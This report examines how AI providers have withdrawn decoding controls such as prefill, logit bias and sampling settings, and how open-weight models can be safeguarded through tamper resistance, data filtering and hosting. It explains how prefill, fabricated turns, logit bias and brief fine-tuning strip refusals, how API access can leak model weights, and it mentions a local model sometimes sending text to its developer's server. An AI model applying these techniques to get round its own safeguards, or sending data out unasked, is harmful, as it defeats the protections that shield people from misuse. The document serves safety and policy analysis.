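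For open-weight models, the host decides which controls to offer. EmpirioLabs' *gemma 4 26b a4b* documents a hosted version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model that Google released in April 2026. Customers can set the temperature from 0 to 2 and change top-p. Google has removed both settings from its newer Gemini models, but customers who want them can use Gemma through another company.

EmpirioLabs is a small host, so its settings are weak evidence of what the largest hosts offer. But software that lets hosts offer more control is widely available. vLLM supports logit bias and log probabilities as well as sampling settings, and Together AI offers constrained decoding. A host can restrict any of these controls on its own service, but customers can move to another host or run the model themselves.

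### Status in early December 2026

| Control | Provider | Current status | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias combined with log probabilities | OpenAI | Limited since 2024 | Response to research on extracting model secrets |
| Temperature and top-p | OpenAI | Custom values unsupported on GPT-6 Astra | None in the changelog |
| Log probabilities | OpenAI | Unsupported on GPT-6 Astra | None in the changelog |
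| Logit bias | OpenAI | Rejected by reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2, according to a third party | None found in official documentation |
| Prefill | OpenAI | No documented option in the chat API | None |
| Prefill | Anthropic | Rejected by Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5 | None in the release notes |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Anthropic | Custom values rejected by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 | None in the release notes |
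| Forced tool calls | Anthropic | Rejected by Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | None in the release notes |
| Turning reasoning off | Anthropic | Rejected by Fable 5 and Opus 5.5; partly available on Sonnet 5.5 | None in the release notes |
| Editing the conversation before encrypted reasoning | Anthropic | Causes an error or loss of the reasoning; applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and to new accounts on several other models | Preventing distillation |
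| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Google | Ignored by Gemini 3.6 Flash; Google says future generations will return an error | None for the removal; earlier advice cited performance |
| Prefill | Google | Rejected from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards | None in the guide |
| Temperature and top-p | EmpirioLabs | Available for Gemma 4 | Not applicable |

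## What is lost when decoding controls are removed, and are there milder limits?

Many developers used the withdrawn controls for ordinary work, such as producing valid JSON, getting confidence scores and running repeatable experiments. Providers offer replacements for the most common uses but not for a few others, and outside researchers have lost some ways of testing the newest models. Milder limits could preserve more of these uses, but most such limits protect a model's technical secrets better than they protect its refusals.

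### Fixing the form of the output

Prefill let users decide exactly how a reply would begin. Anthropic used to tell customers that prefilling a few sentences could vastly improve Claude's performance when it wasn't behaving as they expected.

Structured outputs work better than prefilling for JSON because a schema governs the whole reply, while a prefill fixes only the start. For ordinary prose, the alternatives to prefilling are weaker. Suppose an insurer's letters must all open with the same approved sentence. The developer can instruct the model to use it, but if the model follows the instruction 99.5% of the time, 50 letters in 10,000 will be wrong. The developer's software can also insert the sentence and ask the model for only the rest, which works unless the model repeats or contradicts the opening.

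The pseudonymous developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had removed prefill without a deprecation period, and published a program that converts each prefill into an instruction. The program saves other developers from rewriting their code, but the model may not follow the instruction.

O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, an article on why language models seem unreliable, points out that developers also lost the ability to regenerate only part of an answer. If a 2,000-token answer went wrong after 1,800 tokens, prefill let the software keep the good part and regenerate only the last 200. Now the developer has to regenerate the whole answer or ask the model for a correction, and either could spoil the part that was right.

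The article also calls for constrained decoding beyond JSON, such as limiting output to legal chess moves. The grammars that OpenAI's GPT-5 models accept already come close to this. Structured output also lets users dictate text, so removing prefill alone does not prevent this.

The replacement for forced tool calls is also incomplete. The strict mode that Anthropic recommends guarantees that a call's inputs are in the right format, but not that the model makes the call. To prompt the call itself, Anthropic tells Opus 5.5 developers to say in the prompt when the tool applies. If a model skips a required call 0.5% of the time, a job with 20 required calls has a 9.5% chance of missing at least one. The developer's software can detect the omission and ask again, but this takes extra time.

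### Classification and confidence

Log probabilities let a developer use the probability of each possible answer, as well as the answer itself. Suppose a clinic uses a model to label patients' messages "routine" or "urgent". For one message, the API returns log probabilities of −0.36 for "routine" and −1.20 for "urgent", which are probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Although "routine" is more likely, the clinic may want a nurse to read any message with at least a 20% chance of being urgent.

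Without log probabilities, the software can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The standard error of the resulting estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $n$ is the number of requests. Estimating a probability of 0.30 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 requests instead of one.

A cheaper replacement is to have the model write its confidence as a number in a schema field. The developer then has to check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If only 78% of its "90%" answers are correct, the developer can treat 90% as 78%. The same correction works for log probabilities, which also distinguish between cases that a model would describe with the same round number.

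Even APIs that return log probabilities may return too few of them. O'Reilly notes that Google's limit of 20 alternatives per token is often too low for large classification tasks. A developer with 50 possible labels would be missing the probabilities for at least 30 of them.

Developers lose less than this suggests when they use reasoning models. Once a model's reasoning has concluded "routine", the model may give that word a probability near 1, however close the decision was. Similarly, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that answers based on the same reasoning mostly agreed on whether to refuse. A developer would need several separate pieces of reasoning anyway to measure the model's uncertainty.

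### Repeating an experiment

With a temperature of zero, a researcher could run two versions of a question once each and attribute most differences between the answers to the wording. At a fixed temperature of 1, answers also change by chance. If a model says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two runs of the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Across 200 such questions, about 36 answers would change even with identical wording.

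The researcher can repeat each question and compare the rates, which takes more queries. But the results reflect the varied answers that customers get, whereas greedy decoding shows only one answer to each question.

A temperature of zero never fully guaranteed identical results either. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) ran two small models with greedy decoding and varied how many requests the software processed together. The models' choice of token without an added bias never changed, but the token scores shifted slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, such a shift could change which one is chosen and then the rest of the reply.

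### Auditing and safety research

Researchers who study shallow alignment use prefill to test whether a model will abandon a harmful reply after the user has written its opening words. Zhang and colleagues could test Claude Sonnet 4 this way, but nobody can repeat the test on Opus 4.6 through the public API. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the newer model's refusals are any deeper.

Anthropic's automated auditor can write the developer's instructions, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try again. It can also have the model write in roles other than the assistant's. Anthropic kept partial-turn prefill because the technique adds "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself, but told the auditor to use it less than before.

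This suggests that losing prefill does little damage to a broad audit of a model's behaviour. The finding doesn't apply to research on how long a refusal lasts, because there the prefill is the test itself. Prefill is also imperfect, because models can sometimes detect that someone else wrote part of their reply, as O'Reilly notes, and may then behave differently.

Anthropic leaves partial prefills out of many of the audit's scores, which makes sense for estimating misuse through the API. But those scores would no longer reflect the risk if Anthropic restored prefilling.

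Removing other controls also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when it reasoned less. On later models that always reason, customers can't weaken refusals by turning reasoning off, but outside researchers can't measure how much the refusals depend on reasoning. Anthropic's open-source auditing program, Petri, works on models from many developers, but researchers who run it through a public API still get only the controls that the API accepts.

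A provider could give selected outsiders the same decoding controls its own auditor has. They could then run the tests that are impossible without those controls, but the provider would choose who tests its models and could withdraw their access after an unwelcome result. Researchers without access also couldn't repeat the work.

### The argument over prefill

People at OpenAI and Anthropic discussed these trade-offs before any of the 2026 removals. In early 2025, Evan Hubinger asked readers of the online forum LessWrong, in *evhub's Shortform*, what Anthropic should do differently. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for safety mistakes, but says his posts don't represent the company's positions.

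Ted Sanders of OpenAI proposed that Anthropic disable prefill. As far as he knew, no model resisted it perfectly. He said OpenAI had disabled it for safety, even though customers loved the extra control. That reason does not appear in OpenAI's API reference. He argued that if every major provider dropped prefill, none would lose customers to a rival that kept it, and that the longer one held out, the more likely the others were to give up and serve their models less safely. Sanders was open to the objection that prefill adds little to what attackers can do with other jailbreaks.

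One reply gave a reason for keeping prefill: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". The writer used "we" to mean Anthropic but gave no test results.

Another commenter thought that disabling prefill gave too little protection to justify losing the feature. They argued that companies generally shouldn't put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of other concerns, except as practice for later problems. They tentatively favoured giving the public access to models without safety training, alongside the ordinary ones. But they accepted that companies would probably need strong resistance to jailbreaks once models could give somewhat more help with biological weapons.

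Abhinav Pola doubted that the benefits of allowing prefill justified the risk. Pola pointed out that Anthropic's public test of its classifiers seemed to allow only one prefilled turn, while real attackers typically use hundreds. In Pola's quick experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined only 1.5% of questions about hazardous biology after a long run of fabricated turns, but declined all of them when the turns appeared as plain text inside the user's message.

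Sanders mainly meant partial-turn prefill, and he said that OpenAI let customers fabricate complete turns. But Pola's experiment used fabricated turns, so it is evidence for restricting those, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done.

Sanders was right that the major providers could all do without prefill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer offer it on their newest models, though there is no sign that they coordinated. His fear about holdouts looks overstated, since OpenAI didn't bring prefill back although Anthropic kept it for about another year.

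The classifier-based defence has only partly held up. The weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues later found in Anthropic's classifiers involved disguised text, not prefill. But those classifiers covered only a few subjects, such as chemical weapons, while a prefill can weaken refusals on any subject, including fraud. Anthropic also dropped prefill within weeks of publishing its stronger classifiers, so however well they resisted prefill, it was not enough for Anthropic to keep the feature.

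The argument that removing prefill hurts developers has weakened most. Structured outputs now cover prefill's most common use, so developers lose less than they would have in early 2025. The danger has also grown. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections because of the model's capabilities, so the commenter's condition for taking jailbreaks more seriously is closer to being met, if it hasn't been already.

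### Limits short of removal

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could learn part of a commercial model through its API, recovering the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The paper also proposed several milder limits. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. The table adds some limits aimed at refusals.

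| Limit | What customers keep | Protection for model secrets | Protection for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on bias values | Small nudges | Weak | Partial |
| List of banned tokens instead of biases | Excluding words | Strong against this attack | Little |
| Logit bias or log probabilities, but not both in one request | Each feature separately | Partial | Little |
| Rate limits | Ordinary use | Partial | Partial |
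| Noise in the scores | Approximate confidence | Strong if there is enough noise | Little |
| Subtracting the highest score before adding bias | Nearly everything | Closes one leak | None |
| Inspecting schemas | Most schemas | None | Partial |
| Verified access | Everything, for approved users | Partial | Partial |

A cap on bias limits how much a user can change a token's probability. With a cap of 1, a user can raise the chance of a complying opening from 1% to 2.7%, or to 6.9% by also lowering the only alternative by 1. With a cap of 5, raising the opening token alone would bring the chance to 60%. But a low cap also defeats the main legitimate purpose of bias, which is to let developers reliably keep a word out. With a cap of 1, a word with a 5% chance of appearing would still have a 1.9% chance after the largest permitted reduction. Caps do even less to protect secrecy. Carlini and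 colleagues found that information could still leak when users had only two bias values to choose from and saw one log probability at a time.

Replacing biases with a list of banned tokens would still let users exclude words and would stop the attack under study. It would do little to protect refusals, because users could also ban the words that refusals start with. An operator could prevent users from banning those words, but they are ordinary words that developers sometimes have good reason to exclude.

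Preventing users from combining logit bias and log probabilities in one request makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it. Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak scores. Preventing such leaks could therefore be another reason to withdraw sampling settings, though no provider has said so.

Noise in the reported log probabilities would do little harm to the clinic in the earlier example. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two scores would change a 70% probability to somewhere between 68% and 72%. But Carlini and colleagues showed that users can recover scores through logit bias even if the API returns no log probabilities. To prevent that, an operator would have to add noise to the scores that the software uses to choose tokens, which could make the text worse.

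Chen and Gong's 2026 result shows how a small engineering change can close a leak with almost no downside for customers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 12, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In exact arithmetic, adding the same biases to both sets would also lead to the same choices. But computers round large numbers more coarsely, so the choices can occasionally differ and reveal information about the original scores.

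Subtracting the highest score from every score before adding any bias fixes this. Both sets then become 0, −1 and −2, so they are identical in every later step. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 differences in the chosen token, while subtracting after the bias removed none. Subtracting first never changed which token the model chose under 9,216 random biases, but it changed 369 of 3,168 choices when they set biases to produce near-ties. It can also change how some repetition penalties work, so operators would need to check those.

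This closes only one leak. Users could still learn the differences between scores, and biases would affect refusals exactly as before.

Rate limits slow down both kinds of attack, but people can open more accounts. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a limit of 20 tries gives one account an 18% chance of success. Someone with 50 accounts gets 1,000 tries and will almost certainly succeed. Carlini and colleagues note that an operator would have to pool records from all its customers to catch this, which creates a privacy risk. They also warn that software for detecting suspicious patterns of requests often fails against people who try to evade it.

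Schemas are easier to inspect in one respect, because the operator receives the whole schema before the model writes anything. A classifier could read it like any other input, and the operator could save the result for customers who reuse the schema. The classifier would need to read the user's request too. It would still make mistakes, so the model would also need its separate way to refuse.

Verified access restricts who can use a control instead of changing the control. According to an O'Reilly article, OpenAI already requires a valid government ID before showing customers summaries of a model's reasoning. The article also suggests that providers create a separate endpoint, or access point, for developers who need advanced features. Identity checks make it easier to ban people and keep them out, but they can't stop a verified user from misusing a feature or losing control of an account.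 They also exclude people who can't or won't provide identification.

In the thread that evhub started, one commenter proposed that government AI safety institutes build secure reading rooms where outside evaluators could test new models early. The government would decide who gets access, which would make evaluators more independent of the companies they test. But a secure room would suit a few professional teams better than the many researchers who now work through public APIs.

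### A worked decision about prefill

Suppose a provider is deciding whether its next model should accept prefill, which 1,000 of its customers use. Of these, 900 want valid JSON, 80 want fixed openings or consistent characters, and 20 need it for partial regeneration or safety research. Structured outputs can replace prefill for the 900, and instructions can replace it for most of the 80, but the remaining 20 have no good replacement.

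Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month to get help with weapons. The best text-only attacks get past the model's training 10% of the time, and prefill attacks 50% of the time. The provider's classifier misses 2% of the harmful answers in both cases.

| Policy | Answers that get past training | Answers the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 1,000 | 20 |
| Prefill for everyone | 5,000 | 100 |
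| Prefill for verified users only | 1,040 | 20.8 |

If verification keeps out 99% of attackers, as in the last row, 100 of the attempts use prefill and 9,900 use text alone. Restricted access then serves the 20 customers and adds less than one harmful answer a month, compared with 80 if everyone has prefill.

The result depends heavily on the classifier's miss rate. If the classifier missed only 0.4% of harmful answers from prefill attacks, opening the feature to everyone would produce 20 harmful answers, the same number as removing it. The miss rate could be that low because users with prefill have less need to disguise harmful text. But an attacker could also combine prefill with a disguise, so the provider should measure the miss rate against attackers who can use both. It should also make sure the classifier reads the text the user supplied, not just the model's continuation.

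For subjects that the classifier doesn't cover, such as fraud, the provider should compare 1,000 harmful answers with 5,000. On these figures, it should remove prefill from its public API and offer it to verified customers through a separate endpoint. If the model were so weak that its harmful answers added little to a web search, the provider could reasonably leave prefill on for everyone.

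## What protects a model once anyone can run its weights?

People who download an open-weight model also choose the software that runs it. Nobody can make them install a classifier, keep logs or limit logit bias, so every serving-layer safeguard becomes optional. The only other safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, and users can change the weights too. Because refusals are easy to remove, some developers try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model. This seems to work better for specialised knowledge, such as facts about particular viruses, than for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill.

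### How retraining removes refusals

At level 5, a user can write the start of any reply, which is called prefill. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models for the research organisation FAR.AI and found all the major open-weight families vulnerable to prefill. Developers can train a model to recover from a bad opening, but users can then retrain it themselves.

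Very little retraining can undo a model's trained safeguards. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A gradient step is a single update to the weights, and building a model takes many thousands of them.

Shallow alignment helps explain why retraining removes the safeguard so quickly. Training makes its largest updates for words to which the model assigns low probability, so retraining on harmful answers mostly changes the opening, where the safeguard is. The model didn't need to learn anything about the harmful subject, because it could already continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

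Qi and colleagues also designed a training objective that limits how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a response, which helped refusals survive fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could use it. Someone who wants to strip the refusals from a downloaded model would use ordinary training instead.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the published weights themselves hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One of the best-known methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during training:

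1. The developer copies the current model and retrains the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage, while preserving its ordinary abilities.

In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

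Here $\theta$ is the published weights, $A(\theta)$ is what they become after a simulated attack $A$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about ordinary performance. Another method, SEAM, aims to make harmful retraining damage the attacker's model.

The average in the first term covers only the attacks the developer rehearsed, and a real attacker can try others. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and SEAM both have this kind of weakness. Papers that introduce such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

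Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, including TAR. The researchers used the weights that each defence's developers had released, so a badly copied defence can't explain the failures.

The researchers scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. This counts only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, for example from 40% to 36%. Without that condition, some models seemed very harmful but had lost so much ability that their answers might have been of little use.

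Searching through settings probably accounts for much of the gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Suppose a defence has a 95% chance of holding against any one setting. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of 40 settings breaks it would be $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. A developer who tests only a few settings could honestly report a strong result. An attacker needs only one setting that works and can then share the retrained model with everyone else.

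The main comparison covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it provides less evidence about the largest models. Still, these results would not justify relying on tamper-resistant training alone to make a dangerous model safe to release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge it has. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little.

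O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They targeted biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. Software then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to matter and went straight into the training set.
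2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the target subject, so that ordinary biology texts could stay.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. They tried the classifier only in the final phase, on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text, where it lowered the document removal rate from 9% to 5%.

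Measuring what a model doesn't know is difficult because a model can beat chance on the standard test without knowing the subject. The test is multiple choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general ability.

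The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the target subject. The models remained resistant to this training, while safeguards added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same retraining did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

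O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining isn't very much. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were originally trained on. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers argue that good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The biology test and related datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder still to assemble, though a government could do it. Filtering therefore offers more protection against people who lack expert knowledge than against those who already have it.

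### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents from training data can miss dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless text, or discard a lot of useful text to catch them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages that quoted it. They filtered individual tokens instead, either leaving the unwanted tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replacing them with a blank marker.

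As a harmless test case, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

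The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it afterwards. The researchers tested resistance to retraining separately and found token filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. That is a large improvement over a weak baseline, since a few steps of retraining usually defeat unlearning.

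Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are much larger than the ones tested. Filtering also didn't stop the models from learning to refuse medical questions, though some researchers had worried that a model needs to understand a subject before it can recognise and decline questions about it.

Filtering training data has worked less well against bad behaviour than against specific knowledge, and removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be abusive, or try to help with a crime, without any precise knowledge. Hacking falls in between because it involves specialised techniques, but a model that understands software well enough can work out many of them.

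### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had filtered hacking material from the training of a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is a further-trained version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model became better at hacking as training went on, and traced this to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming material.

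Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task and succeeded only if it made the target program run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those of two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
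| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This could matter in a long attack. If an attacker needed five such exploits and the results were independent, the chance of getting all five would fall from 61% to 35%. But an attacker can try each one more than three times.

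Filtering deliberate security material out of the training data reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth. Most of the improvement came from the remaining data, which contained no such material except anything the filter missed. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that as long as general programming skill keeps improving, filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it. That seems right, since much of the work of exploiting a bug is finding it, which a model must also do to fix it.

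However, this result is a weaker test of filtering than the biology experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot began with K3, whose weights still contained whatever it had learned about hacking. A model trained from scratch on filtered data might have scored lower, but it would also have cost far more.

Refusals would not have provided enough protection. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, had found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro refused no questions on safety grounds when the testing firm Artificial Analysis later ran its own security tests, so an attacker wouldn't even need to retrain the model.

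Moonshot justifies releasing the weights partly by comparing the model with others. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights more capable at hacking than any existing model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models on public hacking tests, and Moonshot says another open-weight model was already slightly ahead of it.

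The comparison with closed models leaves out the closed models' safeguards. An attacker who uses Claude Fable 5 has to get past its classifiers, while one who downloads K3.1 Pro gets everything the model can do. Releasing K3.1 Pro can therefore add to what attackers can do, even if several closed models are more capable. DeepSeek's model is a more relevant comparison because attackers could already download it.

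### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. A search tool could have the same effect by finding the paper for the user.

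Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the filtered models to use the supplied text. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may not add much in such cases, because anyone with the search tool could read the paper themselves. Their argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where a beginner might not know which papers matter or how to combine them. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The experiments don't settle this, because the models were small and answered only multiple-choice questions.

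This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only when a trusted biologist is using it. Releasing the weights would remove that control, because users would then decide what the model reads.

### Companies that host open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which sets their level of control. The host can run classifiers, keep logs and reject prefills, as Anthropic can for Claude. If it offers fine-tuning, it can also screen the training data and retest the model afterwards. But these measures protect only that host's service.

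The same weights can come with different safeguards depending on who hosts them. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, which had a filter, and through Together AI's, which had none. If nine out of ten hosts add strong filters, an attacker can go to the tenth. A careful host still keeps its own customers from causing harm by accident and makes casual misuse less convenient.

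Hosts matter more for the largest models because few people can run them at home. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (IT之家). An ordinary graphics card can't hold that. But a well-funded criminal group could rent suitable servers, so size only reduces the number of potential attackers.

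Developers could also use licences to influence hosts. Companies that sell K3.1 Pro as a service and earn more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could make filtering a condition of those agreements. This would cover large commercial hosts, but someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to respect a licence.

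### The case for releasing weights

Much of what researchers know about trained safeguards comes from open-weight models. Public APIs don't give them the access they need to compare a chat model with its base model token by token, or to read a refusal signal from its activations. Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's experiments years later on exactly the same model. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how missing knowledge shows up inside a network.

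Users also become less dependent on one company. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, its customers had to wait or switch to another model. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers could have carried on working, and no provider can remove a setting the hospital's software relies on. The hospital can also keep patients' records in the building, although it should still control the model's internet access. Colville describes tests in which a locally run Qwen model very occasionally tried to send a line of text to a server belonging to its developer, Alibaba, probably by accident.

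Moonshot adds that open models help defenders, including teams that maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a serious argument because many of those teams couldn't afford a specialist. But defenders have to find and fix a flaw, then get users to install the fix, while an attacker can start an attack as soon as the model finds a flaw.

The strongest reason for caution is that a release can't be undone. Anthropic could add a new classifier when someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Moonshot can't do that for copies people have already downloaded. Defences in open weights therefore have to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet, which is much harder than holding up until the next update. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

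A developer considering a release should therefore test the model after removing its refusals and giving it search tools, since some users will do both. If the model then adds little to what people can already download, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risk. If it adds a lot, the developer can't rely on the available training methods to contain it, but can still offer the model through an API. Alibaba did this with the full version of its latest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

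Delay can also help. Before the Chinese company Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. The UK institute has estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. Defenders with early access to the strongest closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model.
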